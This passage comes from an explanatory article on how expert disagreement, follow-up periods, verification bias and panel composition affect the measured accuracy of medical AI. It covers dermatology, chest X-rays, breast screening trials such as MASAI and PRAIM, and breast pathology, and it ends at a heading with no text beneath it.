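Annotation certainty can be high even when experts disagree about a case. If 60 per cent of all dermatologists favoured one diagnosis and 40 per cent another, a large enough panel would establish which was more popular, and the annotation certainty would approach 1. An AI that gave only the more popular answer would then get nearly full marks, despite the 40 per cent who disagree. For this reason, Stutz and colleagues also report a stricter measure, set accuracy, which requires the AI's top two or three conditions to match the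 readers' top two or three.

### Results on the test set

At medium reliability, annotation certainty was well below 1 for at least a quarter of the cases. The two statistical models mostly picked out the same cases, with a correlation of 0.9. A much simpler check is how often each dermatologist's list included the top condition from the others' lists. This had a correlation of 0.85 with the Plackett-Luce certainty, so a developer who only wants to find the doubtful cases may not need the statistical models.

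Stutz and colleagues write that the standard evaluation "severely over-estimates performance". There is no single figure for the overestimate, because the adjusted accuracy falls as the reliability, or trust in the readers, falls. They do quantify the uncertainty in the score. At medium reliability, one AI's accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points between the least and most favourable of 1,000 draws.

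A four-point difference is enough to matter when the scores being compared are close. McNulty (2026) reported on a study in which the most experienced dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with 74.2 per cent accuracy and the best AI with 72.2 per cent. If the labels in such a comparison came from a few dermatologists' opinions, a two-point gap could easily depend on how the researchers combined those opinions.

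Set accuracy was much lower than ordinary accuracy, and using it changed the ranking of the four AI models compared. The models were reasonably good at including the readers' top diagnosis but poor at including their second and third. Stutz and colleagues point out that a patient who sees seemingly random conditions listed second and third may be confused or frightened.

The researchers grouped the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk, which is often what matters for deciding whether somebody should see a specialist. These coarser categories raised average certainty, but it stayed low for many cases because the same lists often mixed harmless and dangerous conditions. Developers often report accuracy on high-risk cases separately, but it is uncertain which cases belong in that group. The high-risk cases also had fewer readers on average than the low-risk ones, even though their readers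 named a wider range of conditions.

Stutz and colleagues reviewed some of the least certain cases with two other dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement among the original dermatologists to missing information or inconclusive images and only a little to mistakes. This exercise was informal, but it is consistent with the numerical results, in which raising the reliability did not seem to raise the certainty for at least 250 cases.

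*Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye et al., 2024) reports even more disagreement in one dataset, where panels of three dermatologists disagreed completely on 40.7 per cent of cases. When a panel was unanimous, other dermatologists included its label in their top three suggestions 92 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for the AI. When the panel disagreed completely, the figures were 62 per cent for the dermatologists and 63 per cent for the AI. As with the chest X-rays, the experts' lead disappeared on the cases where the label was least reliable.

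### Vote shares in other medical datasets

Elangovan and colleagues note that studies like the dermatology one do not show whether the problem is limited to one dataset or model. In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler method on several public datasets. The method works for yes-or-no findings and needs no random draws. If three of five readers see a finding, the image counts as 0.6 of a positive and 0.4 of a negative.

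They applied this to the score that Krause and colleagues used for retinal photographs, the chance that an AI ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. Suppose three of five readers call one X-ray abnormal and two of five call another abnormal. A majority vote makes the first positive and the second negative, so an AI that ranks the second above the first is penalised as heavily as if the readers had been unanimous about both. With fractional labels, the penalty is proportional to the difference between the vote shares. Here the difference is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the AI receives a fifth of the full penalty.

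Lionetti and colleagues compared four standard image-recognition models on 13 tasks, three with skin lesions and ten with chest X-rays. Switching to fractional labels changed which model ranked first in four tasks. In the enlarged-heart task on the CheXpert X-rays, for example, VGG-16 moved from third place to first. Under average precision, a related score that gives more weight to the highest-ranked images, the switch changed which model came first in five tasks.

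Some of these changes reflect tiny differences. Lionetti and colleagues also rescored ten models from a public CheXpert leaderboard, and for enlarged hearts the leader fell to sixth place while the fourth-placed model rose to first. But the leader had been only 0.004 ahead of that model, and it finished 0.004 behind. The skin labels are also weaker evidence about experts because students made them. The safest conclusion is that a narrow lead on a leaderboard may depend on how the organisers counted the votes.

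The fractional scores were usually lower, but this doesn't mean the models were worse than people had thought, because even an AI that ranks images perfectly by vote share scores below 1 when several are ambiguous. The better argument for fractional labels is that they make the ranking of models more stable. When the researchers randomly resampled the readers' votes 1,000 times, the models' order was significantly more stable with fractional labels in eight of nine tasks under average precision, and in three of the nine under the other score.

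In *Discrepancy Ratio* (2020), Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues instead compare the AI with the individual readers, taking into account how much the readers disagree with one another. By this measure, their models for two medical imaging tasks did better than the best human experts.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because an AI can agree with individual readers more often than they agree with one another just by always giving the most popular answer. The same was true of the X-rays that divided radiologists.

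The comparison is still useful as a check on scores that rely on one expert. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) compared the diagnoses of several language models with those of individual doctors, and found that scores could differ severalfold depending on which doctor's diagnosis was treated as correct.

### Expert opinion and the probability of disease

All of these methods measure what experts think, not how likely the patient is to have the disease. Inverse rank normalization gives melanoma a share of 37.5 per cent in the invented case, but if 100 patients had spots exactly like that one, biopsies might find melanoma in five of them or in sixty. A dermatologist may list melanoma because missing it would be dangerous, even if it is unlikely. The researchers asked for confidence ratings, which should reduce this effect but may not remove it. The Plackett-Luce model also treats the readers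 as independent, although dermatologists with similar training may make the same mistake.

In an extreme example from *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026), dermatologists failed to identify a single case of basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, in magnified skin images that a group of AI models had all misclassified. A distribution built from their diagnoses would probably have given the cancer very little weight. An AI that copied the dermatologists would have scored well, and consulting more of them would not have helped, as with a pneumothorax too faint for most radiologists to report.

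Stutz and colleagues accept that their plausibilities might not match the true probabilities even with infinitely many readers, because their model of how readers produce lists could be wrong. They reply that every existing benchmark assumes some such model, and that the assumption affects the results even when it is unstated. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers a single label, since that label comes from the same opinions and also hides the disagreement. But it doesn't help someone who wants to know how many melanomas an AI will miss.

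The same limit applies to guarantees built on these distributions. In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz and other researchers adapt a technique that produces a set of possible diagnoses and controls how often the set contains the right one. Without definitive labels, the right diagnosis has to be defined by a distribution estimated from expert opinions.

Agreement among labelers also doesn't show that they are using the right evidence. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compared labels taken from written radiology reports with labels taken from the X-rays. Two annotators working from the reports produced very similar rankings of AI models, but those rankings could differ from the ones based on the X-rays.

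A biopsy gives more direct evidence about a suspicious spot, but a pathologist still has to interpret it. Lionetti and colleagues cite a study of 60 melanoma cases at three Spanish hospitals in which the average kappa between pathologists was only about 0.5.

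## Breast screening: labels confirmed by biopsy and follow-up

Breast screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, usually every two or three years. Researchers can score a reader or an AI against whether each woman was later diagnosed with cancer, without asking a panel what her mammogram shows.

### Biopsies for some women, waiting for the rest

In Germany, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist, and if the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests such as ultrasound. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women through this process. Out of every 1,000, about 42 were recalled, 10 had a biopsy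 and 6 turned out to have cancer.

A biopsy is strong evidence, although pathologists sometimes disagree about the tissue. Only a quarter of the recalled women had one. Doctors cleared the others after more scans, and such decisions can be wrong. *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis in women* (2025) examined Dutch cases in which doctors did not confirm a recalled woman's cancer until months later, or until after a second recall for the same lesion.

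For women who are not recalled, only follow-up can show whether the reading was correct. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next scheduled one, often because the woman has developed symptoms. It is like a fracture in a machine part that had passed inspection. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (2023) followed a typical rule, labelling a woman as having cancer if tissue analysis proved it within 24 months of the mammogram, and as healthy if she went 24 months without a diagnosis.

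### Sensitivity falls as follow-up gets longer

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, recalls 400 and finds cancer in 60 of them. Among the women it cleared, 5 develop an interval cancer in the first year, 11 in the second and 12 in the third. Sensitivity is 60 divided by the total number of cancers known by the end of follow-up.

| Length of follow-up | Found at screening | Interval cancers so far | Sensitivity |
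|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 60 | 5 | 60 ÷ 65 = 92% |
| Two years | 60 | 16 | 60 ÷ 76 = 79% |
| Three years | 60 | 28 | 60 ÷ 88 = 68% |

The radiologists' decisions are the same in every row. Specificity stays at about 96.6 per cent because the few extra cancers barely change the number of healthy women, which is nearly 10,000. The counts are invented but close to the British rates that Houssami and Hunter (2017) give in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*.

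The follow-up period is partly a convention. *How does age affect baseline screening mammography performance measures?* describes the usual American one-year definition of sensitivity as arbitrary, and reports that fewer than 5 per cent of US mammography facilities can link their mammograms to later cancers.

If follow-up runs past the next screening appointment, it also includes the cancers found there, and sensitivity falls further. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, scored Swedish radiologists' past decisions against four lengths of follow-up. The radiologists' sensitivity was 93 per cent with 12 months of follow-up, 73 per cent with 24, 54 per cent with 36 and 33 per cent with 48.

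An AI's measured sensitivity depends just as much on which cancers are counted. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system on the mammograms of 115,973 British women with 39 months of follow-up. The system's sensitivity was 91.3 per cent for the 876 cancers that the original screening had found, but it flagged only about a quarter of the 336 interval cancers and 789 cancers found at the next screen combined. Its overall sensitivity was therefore 54.1 per cent, compared with 43.7 per cent for the first radiologist to read each mammogram.

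Labels that depend on follow-up also arrive too late for day-to-day monitoring. When Kelly and colleagues ran the system in the background at 12 London sites, it would have recalled 11 to 12 per cent of women, compared with about 4 to 5 per cent for the first readers. After roughly two weeks they raised its threshold on the basis of recall rates, because nobody would know the women's outcomes for years.

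### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence on AI in breast screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomized trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) reports the trial's main result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the investigators assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them spot suspicious areas.

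The trial counted interval cancers for two years. The table adds the detection rates reported in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026).

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

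MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method's rate of interval cancers was no more than 20 per cent higher than the old one's. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The AI therefore passed narrowly, but the 12 per cent reduction could easily be due to chance. Interval cancers are so rare that, by the usual formula, a trial would need roughly 1.2 million women to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming a true reduction of that size.

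The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but about two-thirds of it came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from reducing interval cancers. Sensitivity with AI was 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5 per cent, and would have been 78.4 per cent if the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group. Finding more cancers at screening benefits the women only if those cancers would eventually have harmed them.

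### The PRAIM study

PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues, was larger than MASAI but not randomized. At 12 sites, 119 radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use software from Vara, a company that employed some of the researchers. The software tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal. If a radiologist passed a mammogram that the software had classified as highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the area and prompted the radiologist to look again. A woman belonged to the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists used the software.

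After statistical adjustment, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000.

The adjustment matters a great deal because radiologists could see which mammograms the AI had tagged as normal before choosing their software. Some read those with the AI and switched to their ordinary software for the rest, which left more of the suspicious mammograms in the control group. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and the AI group had *more* recalls, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. The researchers corrected for the AI's tag and for which pair of radiologists read the mammogram. They also ran a placebo analysis, in which the AI should have made no difference, and found almost no difference. That is reassuring, but MASAI needed no such correction because women were randomly assigned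 to screening with or without AI.

PRAIM's published results also cannot show how many cancers the radiologists and the AI both missed. The researchers followed women for at least 200 days, long enough to record the results of recalls but not to count interval cancers, so the study reports detection rates rather than sensitivity.

### Nobody biopsies the women who are sent home

Verification bias arises when a test's result affects who gets the examination that would confirm it. Suppose researchers run an AI on old mammograms and it flags 100 women whom the radiologists had not recalled for further tests. Twenty of them had cancer at the time, but only five were diagnosed within two years. The researchers would count five of the AI's flags as correct and 95 as false alarms, although 15 of those 95 women had cancer. They would also count the radiologists as correct for not recalling those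 15.

*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (2023) acknowledges this problem in its Danish data and warns that the problem may favour the human readers. It is common in other studies too. Only seven of the 13 studies reviewed in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026) checked women with clear mammograms against a cancer registry.

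Longer follow-up helps because it reveals more of the hidden cancers. In Schurz and colleagues' data, the radiologists beat all three AI systems at 12 and 24 months, but the systems matched them at 36. The researchers conclude that 36 months is the shortest period that avoids favouring the radiologists. That is plausible, but a longer period also counts cancers that had not yet formed when the mammogram was taken. An AI could score better on those by recognising women at high risk, without detecting any cancer that the radiologists had missed.

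Another remedy is to act on the AI's flags. In PRAIM, the safety net alerted radiologists to 2,233 mammograms that they had judged normal. They accepted 1,077 of these alerts, 204 of which led to a cancer diagnosis. In a study of old mammograms, many of these 204 might have counted as false alarms. But the radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up can show how many of those alerts were correct.

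Randomization avoids much of the problem. The two groups in MASAI should have started with about the same number of cancers, so if one way of reading misses more of the cancers that soon cause symptoms, the group read that way should have more interval cancers. The comparison includes all the women in each group and doesn't require knowing the correct reading of any particular mammogram. However, it provides little information about missed cancers that cause no symptoms for more than two years.

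### Some cancers were not there to see

Under follow-up labels, cancers that were invisible at screening also count as radiologists' errors. Houssami and Hunter found that when radiologists re-examine the mammograms taken before interval cancers were diagnosed, they consistently judge most of the cancers to have been invisible at screening and about 20 to 25 per cent to have been missed. Screening in MASAI's control group had a sensitivity of 73.8 per cent, but the radiologists did not necessarily overlook a visible tumour in the other 26 per cent of women with cancer.

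Randomization spreads cancers that are invisible on mammograms evenly between the groups being compared, so they lower the sensitivity of both without favouring either. They are a bigger problem for an absolute standard, such as "find 90 per cent of cancers", which may be impossible to meet with a mammogram alone.

Deciding whether a cancer was missed or was invisible at screening again requires a panel of experts. Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, had three Norwegian radiologists review the screening images of 46 interval cancers together. (Tomosynthesis is a form of mammography that shows the breast in thin layers.) The radiologists judged that 19 cancers had left no sign that warranted a recall, 19 had left faint or nonspecific signs, and 8 had been obvious.

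These radiologists knew where each cancer had later appeared, which makes a faint mark easier to see and harder to dismiss. Houssami and Hunter cite a pilot study in which reviewers who knew they were looking at interval cancers called more of them visible than reviewers who came across the same images during routine work. To limit the effect of hindsight, the radiologists in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021) looked at the screening mammogram before the one taken at diagnosis.

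An Italian study that Houssami and Hunter describe went further by mixing the mammograms with normal ones and giving them to three radiologists who did not know which were which. The study classed a cancer as not visible if none of them recalled the woman, and as showing minimal signs if only one did. This is probably the fairest way to decide what a radiologist could have seen. But it is a majority vote, so, like the chest X-ray panels, it gives an AI no credit for detecting a real sign that is too faint for most radiologists to see.

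### Some cancers would never have caused harm

Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or shortened the patient's life. The biopsy result is correct, but the woman receives treatment she did not need. The main concern is ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the cancerous cells are still confined to the milk ducts. According to *Artificial intelligence in the radiologic assessment of ductal carcinoma in situ* (2026), only some of these cases become invasive, yet doctors usually treat them much like invasive cancer.

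PRAIM gives some reason to worry. About 60% of the extra cancers found in the AI group, one per 1,000 women, were carcinoma in situ. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was small enough to be due to chance, and the AI group had fewer invasive cancers of the most aggressive grade. Eisemann and colleagues reply that some of the in situ cases might otherwise have been found later as invasive cancers, and that it will take two to three years of follow-up to learn how many.

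The European Cancer Prevention Organization's paper draws a more confident conclusion about MASAI. Most of the extra cancers found in the trial were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the paper interprets as a sign of real benefit. Screening is meant to catch such cancers, but an invasive cancer that was never going to grow would also be small and confined to the breast.

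Nobody can tell whether a particular woman's cancer was overdiagnosed, because treatment prevents anyone from seeing what it would have done. Researchers have to estimate how many cancers there would have been without screening, and they disagree. Allegretto, in *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening*, reports a British estimate that 3.7 per cent of the cancers found at screening were overdiagnosed. Kopans, a radiologist, criticized much higher American estimates for relying on a guess about how fast breast cancer would have increased without screening.

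A randomized trial offers a better test if follow-up is long enough. In MASAI, the AI group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening and 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 than the control group, or about 1.2 more diagnoses in all. If the AI only found cancers earlier, the control group should catch up as cancers appear at later screens. An excess that never disappears would suggest overdiagnosis. The test works only if the control group's later screens don't use AI, since an AI would find the harmless cancers in that group too. Kristina Lång, who leads MASAI, told Allegretto that her team plans to study the next screening round (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*).

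The choice of label can also reduce the incentive to find harmless disease. If every cancer counts equally, a developer gets as much credit for detecting a slow-growing carcinoma in situ as for detecting an aggressive tumour. Kelly and colleagues reported separate results for higher-risk cancers, meaning all invasive cancers and high-grade carcinoma in situ. Their AI detected 55 per cent of these, compared with 44 per cent for the first reader. A commentary in the New Statesman (2025) argued that research money would be better spent on using AI to identify tumours that do not need treatment.

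### Seeing a cancer now and predicting one later

Follow-up labels make it easy to confuse the requirement to detect cancer with the requirement to predict it. An AI meets the first by marking any cancer visible on the current mammogram, and the second by estimating the chance that doctors will find cancer in the woman within, say, three years. It could predict well by recognising dense breast tissue or other signs of risk, without detecting a tumour. Recalling the woman makes sense if there is something to examine. If she only has a raised risk, an earlier next screen or a more sensitive type of scan may be more useful.

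An AI can get better at flagging cancers found at screening without getting better at flagging interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared two versions of the same commercial system on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1 per cent for the older version. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45 per cent.

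The location of the AI's mark helps to show which of the two it is doing. In Kelly and colleagues' study, Google's system marked the correct breast in 88 per cent of the interval cancers it flagged, but the exact lesion in only 58 per cent. In Moshina and colleagues' review, a different AI gave a raised score to 27 of the 46 mammograms that preceded an interval cancer (59 per cent). It marked the right place on 16 of the 46 (35 per cent). The radiologists also saw an obvious or significant sign on 10 of those 16 (22 per cent of the 46).

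A test of prediction could use the first of these figures if it also counted how many healthy women got a raised score. A test of seeing needs the second or third, depending on whether radiologists are the final authority on what is visible. Moshina and colleagues' review included a woman screened in 2019 at age 63. The AI gave her mammogram its highest score and marked a spot in the right breast, where doctors diagnosed carcinoma in situ in 2021. The three reviewers knew this but still found nothing on the 2019 images that warranted a recall.

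## Breast biopsies: disagreement among pathologists

In the screening studies, a suspicious spot counted as cancer because a pathologist had examined a thin slice of the tissue under a microscope and called it cancer, but another pathologist might have disagreed. Elmore, Longton and Carney (2015), in *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, measured how often pathologists disagree. They recruited 115 pathologists in eight US states and gave each 60 biopsies from a collection of 240, with one slide per biopsy.

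The study used four categories. The two most serious were invasive carcinoma and carcinoma in situ. The third was atypia, an overgrowth of cells that look abnormal, but not abnormal enough to count as cancer. The fourth, benign, covered anything milder.

### Three specialists at one microscope

A panel of three well-known breast pathologists set the reference standard, as Oster, Carney and colleagues (2013) describe in *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*. Each member first read every slide alone. The three then met to view the disputed slides through a microscope with several eyepieces, and discussed each slide until they all accepted one diagnosis. They knew who held which opinion, unlike the radiologists in Duggan and colleagues' experiment.

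Before any discussion, the three pathologists agreed on 180 of the 240 biopsies (75 per cent). Some of their disagreements were slips. In one biopsy that was mostly carcinoma in situ, two of them overlooked a tiny area of invasive cancer, which they acknowledged at the meeting. A majority vote before the meeting would probably have produced the wrong label.

The table shows how the 115 pathologists' diagnoses compared with the panel's final ones. The last column gives the panel members' own first readings.

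| Panel's diagnosis | Pathologists agreed | More serious diagnosis | Less serious diagnosis | Panel members' first readings agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive carcinoma | 96% | – | 4% | 97% |
| Carcinoma in situ | 84% | 3% | 13% | 97% |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% | 80% |
| Benign | 87% | 13% | – | 91% |

Overall, the pathologists agreed with the panel's consensus 75.3 per cent of the time. The panel members agreed with it more often, but they had helped to write it.

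Elmore and colleagues tested whether the disagreement arose because the panel had an unusual idea of atypia. They found 17 biopsies on which the panel had at first been split and had then settled on a diagnosis that differed from the participants' most common one. Replacing the panel's diagnosis with the participants' most common one, or excluding the 17 biopsies, barely changed the results, so most of the disagreement was among the participants themselves.

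The laboratory magazine CLP, in *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration*, reported that pathologists were unhappy with the suggestion that a quarter of their diagnoses might be wrong. They had some reason to be unhappy, because participants saw only one slide per case and could not order extra stains or ask a colleague, as they could at work. Atypia also made up 30 per cent of the test cases but only 4 to 10 per cent of ordinary biopsies.

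Suppose a laboratory receives 100 biopsies, of which the panel would call 60 benign, 7 atypia, 8 carcinoma in situ and 25 invasive. At the rates in the table, its pathologists would match the panel on about 86 of them, rather than 75. But they would correctly identify only about 3 of the 7 cases of atypia, and they would diagnose atypia or something more serious in about 8 of the 60 benign biopsies. Many women told that they had atypia would have tissue that the panel considered benign.

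The pathologists had some idea which of their readings were more likely to differ from the panel's. They wanted a second opinion on 36 per cent of their readings, and agreed with the panel on 63 per cent of those, compared with 82 per cent of the rest.

### Why atypia is hard

An editorial published with the study, quoted in CLP's *Study examines diagnostic accuracy pathologists interpreting breast biopsies*, points out that breast tissue varies continuously from normal to cancerous, but pathologists have to divide it into categories because treatment comes in categories. Atypia falls in the middle of this range, so a pathologist can miss it by rating the tissue as either less or more abnormal than it is.

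Treatment depends on the diagnosis. A woman with carcinoma in situ may have surgery, radiation or hormone treatment. A woman with atypia may be offered closer monitoring or a preventive drug, and one with a benign result needs neither. Elmore and colleagues gave participants no standard definitions and didn't tell them whether to take treatment into account. One pathologist might call a small borderline lesion atypia because surgery seems excessive, while a colleague who sees the same cells calls it carcinoma in situ.

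The boundary between two scores can also become important long after it was set. Pathologists stain breast cancers for HER2, a protein that some drugs target, and score the staining as 0, 1+, 2+ or 3+. According to *Independent Validation of a HER2-Low Focused Immunohistochemistry Scoring System* (2025), the distinction between 0 and 1+ had no practical effect for two decades. It now helps determine which patients with metastatic breast cancer can receive the drug trastuzumab deruxtecan, although cancers with low HER2 are not a biologically distinct group. A disagreement between pathologists over these two scores can therefore keep a patient from getting the drug.

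### Why waiting doesn't give the answer

Follow-up helped to fix the labels for mammograms. It is much less useful for borderline biopsies because the diagnosis changes what happens next.

Suppose 200 women have identical breast lesions, and 20 in every 100 would develop invasive cancer within ten years if left untreated. One pathologist examines half of the women's biopsies and diagnoses carcinoma in situ. These women have surgery, and 5 of them develop invasive cancer. Another pathologist examines the other half and diagnoses atypia. Doctors monitor these women without operating, and 20 of them develop invasive cancer. A researcher who judged the diagnoses by the outcomes would conclude that atypia was more dangerous than carcinoma in situ, even though the lesions were the same.

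A single patient's outcome doesn't show whether her diagnosis was correct either. Nobody can tell whether a woman who stays healthy after surgery needed it, as with overdiagnosed cancers. If a woman had a benign diagnosis and develops cancer years later, the pathologist may still have been right about the tissue on the slide. Atypia raises the risk of cancer but doesn't make it certain, so a woman who stays healthy may still have had atypia.

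A biopsy can also remove the evidence. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 British and Irish experts reviewed ten screening biopsies that local pathologists could not agree on. The organisers had chosen only cases in which a second, larger sample contained no atypia and the next mammogram was normal. One would expect those results if there had never been any atypia, but also if the first biopsy had removed it all.

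A trial that randomly assigned women with borderline lesions to surgery or monitoring would show which policy was better on average, but not which diagnosis was right. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge having no evidence that their panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than the participants' diagnoses do.

### The score depends on who is on the panel

Developers of pathology AI therefore rely on panels too. For example, *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures for Automated Differentiation* used the consensus of three pathologists to label 240 digital breast slides. Three other pathologists might have labelled some of those slides differently.

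Shamshoian and colleagues (2026), in *Examination of Pathologist–AI Interactions and Their Impact on Pathologist Accuracy*, studied this problem in AIM-HER2, PathAI's tool for scoring HER2 staining. Twenty pathologists scored 200 breast cancers with and without the tool, at least three weeks apart, and five other experts supplied the reference scores by eye. The pathologists agreed with one another more when they used the tool, but the tool's own measured accuracy was "highly dependent on reference panel composition". The abstract gives no figure for the size of the effect.

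An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose five experts disagree about 60 of the 200 slides, with the same two always saying 0 and the other three always saying 1+. A developer who can afford only three experts picks them from these five. If the panel includes both of the stricter experts, the majority label is 0 on all 60 slides. With any other panel, it is 1+. A tool that labels these slides 1+ loses 30 percentage points with some panels and none with others. The difference in threshold is consistent, so it doesn't cancel out, however many slides the test contains. Disagreements between panels on the divided chest X-rays did partly cancel out over many images, because each vote was a separate coin toss.

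Pathologists disagree over HER2 status often enough for this to matter, though estimates of how often vary widely. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence in classifying HER2 status* cites one study in which pathologists agreed on 29 per cent of cases and another in which they agreed on 94 per cent.

Leaving out disputed slides hides the disagreement among experts. Targeted Oncology (2025) reported that another HER2 tool agreed with the reference score 92.1 per cent of the time, but this figure excluded 28 of the study's 120 slides because fewer than four of the five experts had given them the same score.

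### When annotators have seen an AI's suggestions

The labels can also change when software helps the experts. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, studied this with *NuCLS* (2021), a collection of breast cancer images in which pathologists and others marked individual cell nuclei. Five pathologists had marked the same images twice, first without help and later with an algorithm's suggestions. Olayinka compared their answers on 1,144 possible nuclei with those of HoVer-Net, an AI that had played no part in the suggestions.

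The pathologists' answers matched HoVer-Net's 54.7 per cent of the time under both conditions, even though the pathologists changed 19.6 per cent of their answers. They moved towards HoVer-Net's answer 515 times and away from it 503 times, so the changes almost cancelled out. The equal rates therefore don't show that the suggestions made no difference.

The suggestions didn't necessarily cause those changes. Anyone who marks the same images twice will change some answers, and the pathologists always worked without suggestions first, so they had more experience the second time.

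The 54.7 per cent agreement is hard to interpret. The pathologists reported a nucleus at roughly 84 per cent of the places and HoVer-Net at 52 per cent, so they would have agreed about 51 per cent of the time by chance, and kappa is only about 0.07. But these were selected places in images from five patients, so the low kappa is weak evidence of how HoVer-Net performs on whole slides.

Olayinka also asked how well the AI would agree with a new pathologist, since the five in the study were only a sample. To estimate this, a computer simulates new pathologists and compares them with the AI. The simulation uses a Bayesian model in which each pathologist has a general tendency to mark nuclei, plus their own reactions to particular images and places.

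The simplest version of the model predicts 52.8 per cent agreement for work without suggestions, with a 95 per cent interval from 52.2 to 53.5. This narrow interval covers only the uncertainty that the model includes. If the model also assumes that nuclei that are easy for people are easy for the AI, the prediction rises to 57.9 per cent. Leaving out one patient at a time moves it between 50 and 65 per cent, and varying the assumed link between the AI's answers and the pathologists' moves it between 42 and 63 per cent.

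The models also perform worst in the case that matters most here, when the link between the AI's answers and the readers' differs between the two conditions. This might happen if suggestions made readers more likely to agree with the AI. In data Olayinka simulated with such a difference, agreement with the AI rose by about 2.8 percentage points, but the two models estimated rises of only 0.3 and 0.5 points on average. Their estimates of almost no difference in the real data are therefore weak evidence that suggestions don't make readers more likely to agree with an AI.

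### One experiment, two sets of labels

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how the choice of labels can affect whether AI help seems to work. In the experiment, 51 Hungarian high-school students looked at 50 knee X-rays and decided whether each knee had osteoarthritis. They did this once with an AI and once without, 28 days apart and in random order. In the AI session, they gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one.

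The researchers deliberately used a mediocre AI. It was trained on the labels in a public collection of knee X-rays and matched those labels on 35 of the 50 test images.

Doctors grade osteoarthritis from 0 (none) to 4, where grade 1 means doubtful osteoarthritis. According to the public labels, half of the 50 knees were grade 0, half were grade 2 or above, and none were grade 1. The researchers then had a radiologist and two trainee radiologists grade the images without seeing those labels or the AI's answers, and settle their disagreements in a meeting. This panel put 23 of the knees in grade 1. It also moved five knees from grade 0 to grade 2 or above.

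The table shows the effect of AI help under each scoring method. An odds ratio above 1 means the students were more likely to be right with the AI.

| Labels | Images | Odds ratio | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public labels | All 50 | 1.23 | Yes |
| Public labels | The 23 the panel called grade 1 | 1.37 | Yes |
| Public labels | The other 27 | 1.14 | No |
| Panel | The other 27 | 1.16 | No |
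| Panel, grade 1 counted as healthy | All 50 | 1.02 | No |
| Panel, grade 1 counted as diseased | All 50 | 1.11 | No |

Measured against the public labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4 to 65.3 per cent with the AI's help. Measured against the panel's labels, their accuracy on the 27 clearer images rose from 78.4 to 80.8 per cent, a rise that could be due to chance. But on those 27 images the two sets of labels gave almost the same odds ratio. Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 doubtful knees. On those knees, students switched to the public label 116 times after seeing the AI's answer, and away from it 26 times. If the panel was right that these X-rays don't settle the question, the students had learned to guess the public collection's labels.

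Extraverted students were significantly less accurate when judged by the public labels, but slightly more accurate, though not significantly, when judged by the panel's labels. Baltay and colleagues sensibly treat this as a warning about small studies and draw no conclusion about extraverts.

The panel's labels are not necessarily better than the public ones. Two of the panel's three members were still in training, their kappa before discussion was only 0.18 on the five grades, and their grades were somewhat higher than those in the public collection. Baltay and colleagues claim only that the conclusion changed with the labels. The AI called three of the five regraded knees diseased. The panel agreed, but these calls counted as errors under the public labels, so the AI was not merely repeating the labels it had learned from.

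### How an AI comes to help write its own test

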